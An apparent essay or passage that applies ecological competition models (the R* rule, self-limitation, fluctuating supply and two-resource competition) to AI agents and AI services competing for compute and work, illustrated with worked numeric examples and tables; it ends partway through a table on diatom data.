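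Grazing can protect diversity because when one size class of phytoplankton becomes common, the animals that eat it multiply and its loss rate rises. Each size class may then stop growing before it has lowered the nutrients enough to exclude the others. The basic R* model keeps the loss rate fixed, so someone who applied it knowing only the phytoplankton's nutrient needs would predict too few survivors. Levin's version of competitive exclusion allows for the effect of grazing because it counts predators as limiting factors. An economy could have similar checks, such as competition law that restricts a firm more as its market share grows.

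### How far the evidence reaches

*Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* reports an outdoor tank experiment that compared R* values measured in the laboratory with changes in natural phytoplankton communities. Species with a low R* for the limiting resource tended to increase their share, as the rule predicts. But this pattern depended largely on one strong competitor, *Desmodesmus armatus*, and one weak one, a species of *Oocystis*. Some other species with low R* values did not increase their share. In this experiment, R* was informative about the strongest and weakest competitors but a poor guide to the species in between.

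*Desmodesmus* also came to dominate under three kinds of resource supply, and the researchers found no support for the common assumption that species trade off one ability against another. AI agents might not face such a trade-off either, if better engineering made some both cheaper to run and faster to expand.

There is still little evidence on whether the rule holds for larger organisms. Ju and DeAngelis (2008), in _The R* rule and energy flux in a plant-nutrient ecosystem_, described the support for the rule as impressive but noted that nearly all of it came from bacteria, phytoplankton and zooplankton. One reason is that experiments on larger organisms take longer. Competition between bacteria can finish in days, while Wedin and Tilman's grasses needed years, and a full test with trees could take longer than several research careers.

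The rule is therefore most reliable for small organisms in well-mixed water, with a steady supply and one limiting nutrient. There it usually predicts the right winner, and often the approximate timing. How well it applies to an economy will depend partly on which resource is scarce. An online marketplace where every AI agent can bid for the same jobs is somewhat like a stirred vessel. Chips that one company has reserved for years are more like the light in the fertilised plots, because a rival with lower needs can't reach them.

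Researchers could test the rule directly with AI agents in a simulated market. They could run each agent alone, measure the lowest level of available work at which it covers its costs, and publish a forecast before the agents compete. The most informative pairings would set a frugal agent against one that grows faster when work is plentiful, and would start with enough work for the faster agent to build a lead.

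## Low needs and limited wants are different traits

In the laboratory experiments that the R* rule predicts well, the winning species kept multiplying until almost nothing was left for its rival. No strain of *E. coli* stopped dividing early and left the rest of the tryptophan to *Pseudomonas*. An AI agent with limited wants would stop while resources remained, so the experiments don't show how it would fare.

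F likewise displaced E by growing until too little was left for E to survive. If F's growth is capped, F can no longer displace E this way, and the same equations give the size at which each competitor settles.

### The contest with a ceiling

Suppose F stops growing at 2 units of population, even though it could grow further. It then takes in only enough resource to replace its losses, which are a tenth of its population per period. Everything else stays as before, with a supply level of 20, loss and flow rates of 0.1 and yields of 1. The results below follow from the model's equations for these two invented competitors and don't forecast shares in any real market.

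On its own, F now consumes 0.2 units of resource per period. Free resource settles where net inflow, 0.1 × (20 − R), equals that consumption, which gives R = 18, or nine tenths of the full supply level. At that level, a newly arrived E grows at 1.19 per period, almost as fast as in an empty vessel. If it starts with 0.1 units, it reaches 17 units within six periods.

E stops growing when it has drawn free resource down to its R* of 0.526. F can easily maintain itself at that level, since it could still grow at 0.072 per period if it chose to. The free resource and the two populations add up to 20, and F's population is 2, so E ends with 20 − 0.526 − 2 = 17.47 units, about 90 per cent of the combined population.

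The order of arrival doesn't matter. If both start with 0.1 units, F reaches its ceiling a little after period 20 and stays at 2 units, while E keeps the rest. Without the ceiling, F would have overtaken E around period 54.

### How high the ceiling would have to be

F could still exclude E if its ceiling were high enough. With a ceiling of C units, F on its own leaves 20 − C units of resource free. E cannot grow if that is 0.526 or less, so C must be at least 19.47. Without any ceiling F would reach 19.75 units, so it would have to grow to almost 99 per cent of that level to exclude E. An agent with so high a ceiling is satiable only in a technical sense. With a ceiling of 10, F would hold about half of the total, and with a ceiling of 19 it would still leave room for a small population of E.

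A capped F could also be safe from E if supply were very low. With a ceiling of 2 units, F leaves too little for E when supply is below about 2.5. Above that level, every extra unit goes to E.

The calculation assumes that F takes in less once it stops growing. It might instead keep taking in as much as it can, for example by accepting every available job and paying the profit to its owner rather than buying more machines. With a ceiling of 2 units, E still enters and ends with 16.0 units, although F now gets 18 per cent of the resource that the two consume. But F could now keep E out with a ceiling of only 11.3 units. At a resource level of 0.526, each unit of F can take in 0.172 units per period but needs only 0.1 for upkeep. Limiting an agent's size therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent leaves much for others, because it may go on consuming more than it needs.

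A capped F also survives only while E remains less frugal. If E's K fell from 10 to 4, its R* would fall to 0.21, and E would draw the free resource down to that level. F would then shrink by about 1.3 per cent per period and slowly die out. Its small size would not protect it, because each unit of F needs a resource level of 0.25 however few units there are. Before the improvement, E would also be almost nine times F's size, so it might have more to devote to finding one.

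### Four kinds of agent

Combining a low or high R* with limited or open-ended growth gives four kinds of agent. The table shows how each would fare against an uncapped E and an uncapped F, with the satiable agents capped at 2 units.

| Agent | R* | Against an uncapped E | Against an uncapped F |
|---|---|---|---|
| F without a ceiling | 0.25 | Excludes E and ends with 19.75 units | Tie |
| F with a ceiling | 0.25 | Keeps 2 units, while E has 17.47 | Tie, with at most 2 units |
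| E without a ceiling | 0.526 | Tie | Dies out |
| E with a ceiling | 0.526 | Tie, with at most 2 units | Dies out |

An agent needs a low R* to survive and open-ended growth to get a large share. The frugal expansionist has both. If all four kinds started together, both versions of E would disappear, the capped F would have 2 units, and the uncapped F would have the other 17.75.

The ties arise because agents with the same R* cannot starve one another. A satiable agent would lose instead of tying if it needed even slightly more resources to run than an otherwise identical agent without a cap.

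Satiable agents do well when they compete only with one another. If a capped F and a capped E share the vessel, they consume 0.4 units per period and leave free resource at 16, far more than either needs. Even E, which needs more than F, can survive indefinitely. But an uncapped F, even starting from a tiny population, would draw the resource down to 0.25. The capped E would then die out, even though it had only ever competed for a small share.

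So the R* rule supports only the narrow claim that a modest agent can survive next to an expansionist if it is the more frugal of the two. That may satisfy someone who wants modest agents to survive, but not someone worried about who controls most of the compute.

### Why a brake on growth allows coexistence

F's ceiling is a form of self-limitation, which is central to theories of coexistence. Chesson's *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* divides the mechanisms behind coexistence into two kinds. Equalizing mechanisms make species more similar in average fitness. Stabilizing mechanisms, which Chesson considers essential for stable coexistence, increase the harm that members of a species do to one another relative to the harm they do to other species. Roughly, competitors can coexist when each limits itself more than it limits the others.

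One way to test for stable coexistence is to check whether each competitor can recover after becoming rare. Without a ceiling on F, only F passes this test, but with F capped at 2 units, both pass. The ceiling therefore helps E recover from low numbers without making recovery harder for F. Clark and colleagues warn that this test doesn't guarantee coexistence, especially in communities with many species, so a proof of where the populations end up is more reassuring.

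Masci and colleagues supply one for competitors like the attached bacteria described earlier. Suppose one competitor has no self-limitation and draws the resource down to its R*. Each self-limited competitor survives if it can grow at that resource level when its numbers are very small. It then settles at the size where its growth just covers its losses, and the competitor without self-limitation gets whatever remains. The populations approach this state from any starting numbers above zero.

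This explains why only one of the two competitors has to limit itself for both to survive. E has no limit, and it coexists with the capped F because F can break even at 0.25. A self-limited competitor with the higher R* would die out, as the capped E does in the table. The proof assumes that self-limitation increases smoothly with population, so the sudden stop at 2 units is a simplification.

Self-limitation also invalidates a step in the usual argument for exclusion. *Mechanisms promoting biodiversity in ecosystems* (Kang, Niu and Wang, 2024) describes the classical proof by MacArthur and the ecologist Richard Levins, which assumes that each consumer's growth depends only on the resource, so each has a single break-even level. A capped F's growth also depends on its own size, so F can hold steady at any resource level above 0.25, including E's 0.526.

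Under Levin's version of competitive exclusion, the example could now be counted as having two limiting factors, the resource for E and the ceiling for F, so two competitors could coexist without breaking the rule. But Clark and colleagues point out that self-limitation is difficult to measure and model as a limiting factor, so counting it as one may be of little use in practice.

### How strong the brake must be

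*A new hypothesis to explain the coexistence of n species* (Lobry and Harmand, 2006) proposes a physical reason for self-limitation in microbes. As a colony grows, its outer cells use up the nutrient before it reaches the cells inside, so a smaller fraction of the colony grows, even if the surrounding liquid contains plenty of the nutrient.

In a simulation of four species competing for one nutrient, one species displaced the other three when there was no self-limitation. Its maximum growth rate was 1.0, compared with 1.6 for the fastest species, but the growth constants give it the lowest R*, at 0.050 compared with 0.057 to 0.063 for the others. With self-limitation, all four species survived.

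They also let each species' growth slow in response to the others' numbers. All four species still survived when the others' numbers slowed a species' growth a tenth as much as its own did. At 55 per cent, at least one species disappeared, even though each still limited itself more than it directly limited any other. Self-limitation has to be strong enough to offset the differences in competitive ability, which is why Chesson's equalizing mechanisms matter too.

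One condition in Lobry and Harmand's general result is that the supply level must exceed the sum of the resource level that the neediest species requires and the populations that all the species would have at that level. For F and E, this gives 0.526 + C < 20, the same limit on F's ceiling as before.

Other models give similar results. De Leenheer, Angeli and Sontag (2003), in *Crowding effects promote coexistence in the chemostat*, added crowding to the standard model and proved that species can then coexist stably from almost any starting point. In *Intraspecific predator interference promotes biodiversity in ecosystems*, the competing consumers differ only in their death rates, which would normally lead to exclusion, but they can share one resource if members of the same species interfere with one another.

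The biological evidence that self-limitation explains coexistence is weaker than the mathematics. Lobry and Harmand call their explanation a hypothesis that still needs experiments. Kang and colleagues cite two species of beetles that lived on the same flour for more than two years, and two species of flies that shared a food for over 40 weeks. These cases are hard to reconcile with a simple exclusion rule, but they don't show that self-limitation caused the coexistence.

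Kang and colleagues also point out that a popular equation for interference between predators can be derived from a model in which predators chase prey and never interfere with one another. Exclusion still applies in that model, so coexistence found with the equation may be an effect of the approximation. Kang and colleagues avoid this by modeling individual encounters directly, and report that interference within species can let hundreds of consumer species live on one resource.

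These doubts matter less for AI agents whose developers build in a limit on growth, since nobody would have to infer the limit from the agents' coexistence. The design of the limit would still matter, because an agent that slows down gradually does worse than one that stops suddenly.

Suppose that F's growth before losses falls steadily as its population rises, so that it again settles at 2 units when alone. One simple version divides both this growth and F's consumption by 1 + 1.87N, where N is F's population. When E arrives and draws the resource down to 0.526, F's growth no longer covers its losses at 2 units. F survives, but shrinks to 0.39 units, which is about 2 per cent of the total and a fifth of its population under the sudden stop.

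When resources are scarce, the sudden stop leaves F with unused capacity to grow, which it can use to defend its 2 units. With the gradual brake, F's size also slows the growth it needs to replace losses. An agent that wants to keep a modest position in a crowded market would therefore do better to cap its size than to reduce its effort as it grows.

### Whose wants must be limited

An individual organism has limited wants in one sense. A bacterium takes in only so much food per hour, and it divides rather than growing to fill the vessel. But in Tilman's model, the population grows until its total consumption equals the supply.

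The same distinction applies to AI agents. Suppose each copy of F runs on 0.01 units of computing capacity and never tries to get more, but its owner starts another copy whenever the extra income would exceed the cost. The fleet then grows exactly as the uncapped F does. It reaches 1,975 copies, fills 19.75 units and drives E out. The lineage is expansionist even though no copy tries to get more than 0.01 units.

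A test showing that a single copy of a model is modest is therefore weak evidence of how the model would affect its competitors. The limit has to apply to the lineage's total resource use. It could come from the agents' own goals, a decision by their owner or a legal cap on fleet size. The source doesn't matter to the calculation as long as the limit holds, so an agent that wants to expand but can't get permission has the same effect on E as one that is content.

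The number of separate lineages also matters. Suppose nine owners each run a version of F with a ceiling of 2 units. Together they hold 18 units, and E can grow to only 1.47. A tenth owner would raise the combined ceiling to 20 units, enough to draw free resource down to 0.25 and exclude E. Lineages with low ceilings could therefore together hold most of the resource, even though each has a small share.

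But something has to create that many lineages. If people keep founding new ones as long as there is room, the group as a whole grows like an expansionist, even though each member is limited. If the number is fixed at one or two, E takes most of the resource. A forecast for satiable agents therefore has to assume a number of lineages, because the R* rule doesn't provide one.

A limit on a lineage must also survive copying and modification. In the vessel with 2 units of capped F and 17.47 units of E, an altered copy of F that loses its ceiling can spread because E leaves more resource than the copy needs. Starting from 0.001 units and growing at 0.072 per period, the copy catches up with E after about 140 periods and eventually excludes it. The original F can keep its 2 units if its growth stops suddenly at the ceiling, but it dies out along with E if its growth slows gradually.

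F's low needs increase the advantage a copy gains from this loss of restraint. An uncapped copy of E would gain nothing in the same vessel, because the free resource is already at E's break-even level. A frugal lineage that limits itself always has room to grow at its rivals' expense, so any copy that abandons the limit gains an immediate advantage.

Natural selection may not help preserve restraint. *Coevolution of competing Callosobruchus species does not stabilize coexistence*, a study of seed beetles, describes the common expectation that selection will favour traits that weaken competition between species, because avoiding competition can increase fitness. But competition can also favour individuals that tolerate it better or compete harder. If developers or owners copy the highest-earning agents, they could create a similar pressure, and agents with the weakest limits on growth might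 become the most common.

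## When fast growth beats low needs

E grows faster than F when free resource is above 2. With light losses and a constant supply, free resource fell far below that level, and F displaced E. E can win if heavy losses, a growing supply or repeated disasters keep free resource above 2.

### Heavier losses

At a resource level of 2, both competitors grow at 0.333 per period before losses (0.5 × 2 / 3 for F and 2 × 2 / 12 for E). If the loss rate were 0.333, both would have an R* of 2 and would tie. At higher loss rates, both need more than 2 units of free resource to break even, but E needs less than F because it grows faster at those levels.

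| Loss rate (m) | R* of F | R* of E | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | F |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.76 | F |
| 0.333 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| 0.4 | 4 | 2.5 | E |
| 0.5 | None | 3.33 | E |

For m = 0.4, the formula gives 1 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 for F and 10 × 0.4 / 1.6 = 2.5 for E. At a loss rate of 0.5, F has no break-even level because even its maximum growth rate only matches its losses. The R* rule holds throughout the table, but E has the lower R* at loss rates above 0.333.

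An AI agent's losses include worn-out and outdated hardware, rent, and customers who leave. If each period were a year, machines that lasted three years would lose about a third of their original value per period. That is close to the loss rate at which the ranking of F and E changes, but only by coincidence, because the numbers for F and E are invented. Rapid obsolescence would still favour fast growers, for the same reason that a fast flow through a vessel does.

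Abreu and colleagues saw such a reversal in soil bacteria grown in pairs. At the lowest dilution, where they kept a tenth of the culture each day, the slow-growing *Pseudomonas veronii* eliminated the faster-growing *Enterobacter aerogenes*. When they kept only one part in 10,000, *Enterobacter* eliminated *P. veronii*, which could have survived that dilution on its own. The two coexisted at dilutions in between. In another pair, the outcome at intermediate dilutions depended on which species was more common at the start.

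The R* rule predicts that the winner changes at a single loss rate, with no range in which both species survive. The team instead used a model that leaves out the resource and gives each species a coefficient for the harm it does to the other. In this model, extra deaths weaken the slow species' effect on the fast one and strengthen the fast species' effect on the slow one.

For example, suppose the slow species has a maximum growth rate of 1 and the fast one has a rate of 2. The slow species harms the fast one 1.5 times as much as the fast one harms itself, while the fast species harms the slow one half as much as the slow one harms itself. The slow species then wins at added death rates below 0.5, the fast one wins above 0.67, and both survive in between. If the two species harmed each other more strongly, the winner in the middle range would depend on their starting numbers.

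Wild communities may contain few species that can cope with very high losses. In *Growth characteristics of natural microbial populations*, Bulseco, Yang and colleagues (2026) filled two chemostats with water from a coastal pond and raised the flow in steps, from 0.1 to about 1 and then 10 vessel volumes per day. At the highest rate, a microbe must double about every 1.7 hours to avoid being washed out. Diversity fell as the flow rose. Their simulations reproduced this when most simulated species were slow growers that do well on scarce resources, but not when slow and fast types were equally common.

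The experiment always raised the flow rate in the same order, which is a weakness. During the 15.5 days at the lowest rate, the inflow replaced only about one and a half vessel volumes, so even a species that had stopped growing would still have been at about a fifth of its original density. During the three days at the highest rate, it replaced 30 volumes. Some species that disappeared late might have done so at a lower flow rate if that rate had lasted longer. The simulations followed the same schedule, which reduces this problem, but they tested only two mixes of species.

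### A growing supply

Growth in the supply has the same effect on the ranking as extra losses. Suppose the supply grows at a continuous rate g. If the population grows more slowly than that, consumption falls behind supply and free resource rises, which speeds up the population's growth. If the population grows faster than g, free resource falls and growth slows. Free resource therefore settles where net growth equals g:

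μR / (K + R) − m = g

Moving m to the other side gives μR / (K + R) = m + g, which is the break-even equation with m + g in place of m. A competitor must replace its losses and expand by g to keep its share. Solving for R gives K(m + g) / (μ − m − g), and the competitor with the lower value wins. For F and E, the ranking changes when m + g reaches 0.333. With losses of 0.1, F wins if the supply grows at a rate below 0.233 per period, which compounds to about 26 per cent per period.

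In a growing market, the losing type's population can keep growing even as its share tends to zero. Suppose g is 0.3. E holds free resource at 2.5, and at that level F's population grows at 0.257 per period after losses, doubling in less than three periods. But E grows at 0.3, so the ratio of F to E halves about every 16 periods. The same can happen to E when F wins. If g is 0.1, F holds free resource at 0.667, and E still grows at 0.025 per period.

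Growth in supply can therefore keep the loser alive, but it reduces a satiable agent's influence. If an agent stays the same size while the total grows, its share shrinks at rate g, however low its R*. A fast grower may also reach unclaimed resources first, an advantage that the model leaves out.

### Shocks that kill many at once

Before Tilman developed his theory, MacArthur and the biologist E. O. Wilson distinguished two kinds of natural selection in *The Theory of Island Biogeography* (1967). In uncrowded places, r-selection favours organisms that multiply quickly. In crowded places, K-selection favours those that can replace themselves on the least food, which is close to the R* rule. The letters come from the logistic equation, in which r is the growth rate and K is the largest population the environment can support. This K is different from the half-maximum resource level used for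 F and E. Biologists have since largely replaced this scheme with models that include age, growth and more complex life cycles.

Martin and Steinsaltz (2026), in *Evolution of Fast and Slow Life Histories in Resource-Constrained Populations*, use a resource model to revisit this idea, comparing types that have the same R* but reproduce and die at different rates. If one type has twice the μ and twice the m of another, with the same K, the formula gives both the same R*, so the R* rule does not predict which would win. Such ties may arise fairly naturally, because larger animals tend to have lower birth and death rates. Under the scaling rule the paper cites, an animal 16 times as heavy as another would reproduce and die at half the rate.

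Chance can break the tie, because individuals reproduce and die at random. Faster types have more births and deaths in any given time, so their numbers fluctuate more, and these fluctuations tend to reduce a type's share of the population. If 50 members of a population of 100 are fast, ten extra births raise their share to 60 out of 110, a gain of 4.5 percentage points. Ten deaths reduce it to 40 out of 90, a loss of 5.6 points. In their full calculation, Martin and Steinsaltz also account for how the population returns to its normal size, and they still find that slower types have the advantage.

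A fire or flood that kills indiscriminately has the opposite effect, because it leaves the survivors with plentiful resources. Faster-growing types then increase their share until the resource is scarce again. When both forces are at work, selection favours an intermediate growth speed. Both slower and faster variants are more likely than not to lose ground to it.

The favoured speed rises with the square root of the product of disasters' frequency and severity. If disasters were four times as frequent, the favoured speed would double. If they killed 90 per cent instead of 50 per cent, it would rise by about 80 per cent.

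Their formula also implies that random births and deaths have very little effect in large populations. In a population of a million, a disaster that halved the population once every 690,000 average lifetimes would be enough to offset that effect. If agents numbered in the millions, even rare shutdowns that hit them at random would probably matter more than random individual births and deaths, at least between agents with equal R*.

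Whether disasters offset the advantage of slow types depends on the kind of disaster. Martin and Steinsaltz also model a drought, during which reproduction stops and deaths continue at the usual rate. Faster types die faster, so they lose share during the drought and regain exactly that share in the recovery, which leaves the advantage of slow types unchanged.

For AI agents, a cyberattack that disabled machines at random would be like a fire. A slump in paid work might be more like a drought, because agents would have to keep paying their running costs while they couldn't expand. A boom after the slump could make fast expanders look successful even if they had only regained what they lost.

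These results apply to competitors with equal R*. A competitor with a lower R* has a constant advantage, but severe shocks can overcome it. Suppose a disaster removed 90 per cent of both F and E every ten periods. This would add about 0.23 per period to their average losses, bringing the total to 0.33. At a steady loss rate of 0.33, the two would be almost tied, but the disasters also leave resources plentiful for long stretches, when E grows much faster than F, so E would win.

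### Whether speed and low needs really conflict

All of these reversals depend on the growth curves crossing. If F also grew faster than E when resources were plentiful, higher losses, a growing supply and indiscriminate disasters would not help E. The crossing reflects the gleaner–opportunist trade-off, which the ecologist James Grover apparently named in 1990, according to Yamamichi and Letten's *Extending the gleaner–opportunist trade-off* (2022). Grover's gleaner has a low R* and a low maximum growth rate, while his opportunist has a high value of both.

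Evidence for the trade-off is mixed. *The evolution of competitive ability for essential resources* compared populations and found that those with a higher R* also tended to have a higher maximum growth rate, as the trade-off predicts. The relationship was loose, with R* accounting for about 30 per cent of the variation in maximum growth rate for nitrogen, 13 per cent for phosphorus and 11 per cent for light. Many populations must have been better or worse on both measures than the trade-off alone would suggest.

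In *Heterotrophic eukaryotes show a slow-fast continuum, not a gleaner-exploiter trade-off*, Kiørboe and Thomas (2020) looked for a related trade-off between how quickly an organism can acquire food and how quickly it can ingest it. They found no evidence of one in more than 500 species, from single-celled organisms to large mammals. The outdoor tank experiment with algae also failed to support the usual assumption about trade-offs.

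Kiørboe and Thomas's result seriously challenges models that assume the trade-off. It doesn't settle whether species with a low R* grow slowly, because R* also depends on losses. An animal that feeds slowly could still have a low R* if it used little energy and rarely died. Yamamichi and Letten, who have defended the trade-off, acknowledge there is little evidence either way. Measuring growth at many resource levels takes a long time, especially for long-lived species.

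Better engineering might let AI agents avoid this trade-off, but some business choices create one. An agent that keeps spare machines can expand quickly when demand rises, but it still pays for them when demand is low. Whether F and E are realistic opponents may depend more on such choices than on engineering.

### How fluctuations let both types persist

Changing conditions can replace one winner with another, but sometimes they let a gleaner and an opportunist coexist indefinitely on the same resource, even though neither limits its own growth. Yamamichi and Letten trace the idea of such coexistence to a 1973 paper by Stewart and Levin on seasonal supplies. Armstrong and McGehee's 1980 paper *Competitive exclusion* made it influential by showing that the competitors can cause the fluctuations themselves.

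In Armstrong and McGehee's case, the resource is a prey population that reproduces. The gleaner's growth levels off as prey become abundant, so it can't quickly check a rise in prey. Its numbers then overshoot, the prey crash, and the cycle repeats. The average prey level over the cycle can exceed the opportunist's R*, which lets the opportunist invade. The opportunist's growth keeps rising in proportion to the prey, and this damps the cycles. As the opportunist becomes common, prey numbers become steadier, which begins to favour the gleaner again.

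Both types persist because each creates conditions that favour the other. Besides the trade-off, this requires their growth curves to bend by different amounts as the resource increases. If both competitors' growth rose in a straight line with the resource, fluctuations wouldn't allow them to coexist. Chesson later called the general mechanism relative nonlinearity.

F and E can coexist this way if their resource arrives in batches. Suppose there are no losses while they grow. Each time they have used up the resource, someone discards nine tenths of the population and adds a fresh dose. The growth equations then give these results:

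| Resource at the start of each batch | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 3.1 | F wins |
| About 3.1 to 3.6 | Both persist |
| Above about 3.6 | E wins |

When E is common, it quickly uses up the plentiful part of each dose and then consumes the rest slowly, which favors F. The plentiful part lasts longer when F is common, which favors E. These effects allow E and F to coexist only over a narrow range of doses. At a dose of 20, the same as the supply level in the original vessel, E wins easily. A small population of F would multiply about threefold per batch, but it would need to multiply tenfold to replace what was discarded.

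Erez, Lopez and colleagues (2020), in *Nutrient levels and trade-offs control diversity in a serial dilution ecosystem*, found a similar effect of dose size in a model with several nutrients. With small doses, the communities behaved much as they would in a chemostat. With larger doses, species that were good at using the initially most abundant nutrients gained an "early-bird" advantage. They became so numerous that species better at using the remaining nutrients couldn't catch up. Larger doses could raise or lower the number of surviving species, so intermittent supply doesn't reliably protect diversity.

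For AI agents, a government contract that creates thousands of jobs at once might be the equivalent of a large dose. A steady flow of small jobs would be more like the chemostat. The same amount of work per year could therefore favour different agents depending on how it arrived.

Fluctuations can also favour whichever competitor arrives first. Yamamichi and Letten describe cases in which the gleaner keeps the resource steady and the opportunist makes it fluctuate, so each maintains the conditions that favour it and keeps the other out. In a follow-up experiment, *Microbial communities display alternative stable states in a fluctuating environment*, Abreu and colleagues found that *P. veronii* always eliminated a faster species at low daily dilution and always lost to it at high dilution. When the dilution rate fluctuated, the culture could end up in more than one stable state, depending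 on the species' starting numbers.

Surviving shortages can matter as much as growing quickly. In one of Yamamichi and Letten's examples, a species has both the lower R* and the higher maximum growth rate, but its rival shrinks more slowly when the resource has almost run out. Both survive because the first species causes repeated shortages. *Population dynamics of generalist and specialist strategies under feast-famine cycles*, a 2026 modelling study, assumes a trade-off between growing quickly in good times and surviving in bad ones. An AI agent that could shut down using few resources when it had no work might similarly outlast rivals with a lower R*.

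Ecologists disagree about how often fluctuations allow competitors to coexist. Several concluded that this needs unusually favourable conditions, while Yamamichi and Letten argue that newer models allow it more widely. In one of the models they review, rapid evolution undermined coexistence between gleaners and opportunists, although in others rapid adaptation could help. The narrow range for F and E fits the sceptical view, but another pair of growth curves could give a wider range.

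### Whether an equilibrium is near

Computing power for AI is still growing very quickly. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a gap between chip generations, as Nvidia had only recently begun shipping its next one.

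In the m + g result, g should describe growth in total chip capacity, not just in additions, because agents compete for the use of all the chips in operation. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put that growth at 2.6-fold in a year. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

Suppose a satiable lineage holds 10 per cent of all computing power and never adds to it. If the total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the lineage's share falls to about 4 per cent after one year and 0.6 per cent after three. If the lineage instead kept its number of running copies constant, its share of all agents could fall faster, because newer chips can run more agents.

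The same arithmetic already applies to AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's had been growing about fourfold a year. A company that only doubled its computing power in 2025 would have lost a third of its share.

If supply grows 2.6-fold a year, whether E would beat F depends on the length of a period, because their growth rates are per period. If a period is a year, g is about 0.96 and m + g is 1.06. F's maximum growth rate is only 0.5, so it couldn't keep up at any resource level. If a period is a month, g is about 0.08 and m + g is 0.18, so F wins. A forecast would need measurements of how fast real agents can expand when computing power is scarce, in the same units as the growth in supply.

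Growth of this kind can't last forever. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the power used by AI computing at tens of gigawatts worldwide. If capacity grew 2.5-fold a year for another 20 years, it would be about 90 million times larger and, at today's efficiency, would need more power than all the sunlight reaching the Earth provides. Better chips could postpone the limit considerably, so the calculation doesn't show when growth would have to stop.

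A lack of money might slow growth much sooner. In June 2026 Epoch AI reported that capital spending by five large technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They can borrow or raise money from investors, but their spending can't outgrow their income indefinitely. But Epoch AI also found that the total computing power of the Google TPU chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters, so it isn't clear from the recent figures that growth is about to level off.

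Even if chip sales levelled off, equilibrium would not follow straight away. If sales had long been growing 2.5-fold a year and then stopped growing, with no chips retired, the total stock would still rise by about 92 per cent in the first year, 48 per cent in the second and 32 per cent in the third. F gains the advantage when the stock's growth drops below 26 per cent, which would not happen until the fourth year if each period were a year. F would then need time to catch up with E, which took 54 periods in the original contest, where supply was constant from the start.

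Demand for some services could stop growing long before the world's computing power does. The agents providing such a service would then compete for a roughly fixed amount of work. Low needs could determine which of them survived, while fast growth still determined which agents gained the largest share of new computing power.

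## Competition for more than one resource

F and E have so far competed for one resource, but an AI service usually needs several at once. Extra compute doesn't help a service that can't find customers. With two resources, the ratio of their supplies can determine whether one competitor or both survive, even if neither limits its own growth.

Tilman calls two resources essential if a species needs both and can't use one in place of the other. Growth then depends only on whichever is scarcer relative to the species' needs. He cites experiments in which algae grew this way, one with vitamin B12 and phosphate and another with nitrate and phosphate.

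### Two services that need compute and customers

Suppose two hypothetical AI services rent compute and look for customers in the same market. One, called Brief, answers short questions at low prices. It can run on small amounts of spare compute, but it earns little from each customer, so it needs many. The other, called Thorough, does long research jobs at high prices. It can survive when few customers are available, but it needs more spare compute.

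| | Brief | Thorough |
|---|---|---|
| R* for compute | 2 | 5 |
| R* for customers | 6 | 3 |
| Compute used per unit of size | 1 | 3 |
| Customers used per unit of size | 2 | 1 |

As in the chemostat, the market replaces a fixed share of each resource every period, and each service loses that same share of its size.

Tilman's method uses a graph, here with free compute on the horizontal axis and free customers on the vertical axis. Each service has a line of zero net growth, which marks the combinations of compute and customers at which it neither grows nor shrinks. Both lines are L-shaped. Brief's has its corner at 2 units of compute and 6 customers, and Thorough's has its corner at 5 units of compute and 3 customers. Each service grows above and to the right of its line and shrinks on the other side. The lines cross at 5 units of compute and 6 customers, the only point where both services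 can hold steady.

The supply point shows how much of each resource would be available if neither service existed. As a service grows, it moves the market away from that point in the direction of its consumption vector, an arrow whose slope shows the proportions in which the service uses the two resources. Brief's arrow is steep because it uses two customers for every unit of compute, while Thorough's is shallow because it uses three units of compute for every customer. A service on its own stops growing when the market reaches that service's line of zero net growth.

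Hsu, Cheng and Hubbell (1981), in *Exploitative Competition of Microorganisms for Two Complementary Nutrients in Continuous Cultures*, proved that two such competitors coexist, whatever their starting numbers, under three conditions:

- Each has the lower R* for one of the resources.
- Each consumes relatively more of the resource that limits it more where the lines cross.
- The supply ratio lies between the two consumption ratios. This ratio uses only the supply above the crossing point.

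Brief and Thorough meet the first two conditions. Where the lines cross, a shortage of customers limits Brief, which uses relatively more customers, and a shortage of compute limits Thorough, which uses relatively more compute. Whether they meet the third condition depends on the market. If the compute supply is 35, it exceeds the level at the crossing point by 30, so the customer supply must exceed its own level there, 6, by between 10 (a third of 30) and 60 (twice 30). Both services therefore survive when the customer supply is between 16 and 66.

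| Customer supply (compute supply 35) | Size of Brief | Size of Thorough | Free compute | Free customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| 36 | 12 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 80 | 33 | 0 | 2 | 14 |

With a customer supply of 12, Thorough leaves too few customers for Brief to survive. At 36, each service runs short of a different resource before it can exclude the other, so both persist. At 80, the extra customers let Brief expand until only 2 units of compute are free, too few for Thorough to survive. A boom in demand could therefore eliminate a service that had been doing well.

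### Why consumption now matters

The amount a competitor uses per unit of growth can decide which one wins when there are two resources, although it had no effect when there was one. Suppose Brief takes 3 units of compute per unit of size, although it still needs only 1. At a customer supply of 36, it now draws free compute down to 2 and drives Thorough out. Brief ends with 11 units, slightly fewer than the 12 it had when the two coexisted.

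Tilman calls this hoarding, or luxury consumption, and suggests it may be an important competitive strategy. A company that reserved far more computing capacity than it used could have the same effect on rivals that needed more free compute. The waste would do the company little harm in this example.

In other cases the outcome depends on which competitor arrives first. If Brief and Thorough swapped their consumption figures but kept their break-even levels, each would use relatively more of the resource that limits the other. At a customer supply of 36, an established Brief would leave too little compute for Thorough, and an established Thorough would leave too few customers for Brief. Hsu and colleagues proved that the crossing point is unstable in such cases, so even a small lead can decide the outcome.

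Coexistence also requires that neither service be more frugal with both resources. If Thorough's R* for compute fell from 5 to 1.5, it would have the lower R* for both resources and would exclude Brief at any supply ratio that could support Thorough.

### A test with diatoms

Tilman tested the theory on *Asterionella formosa* and another diatom, *Cyclotella meneghiniana*, which both need phosphate and silicate. From his data, Hsu and colleagues calculated the following values for a loss rate of 0.5 per day:

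| | *Asterionella* | *Cyclotella* |
|---|---|---|
| R* for phosphate (micromoles per litre) | 0.025 | 0.417 |
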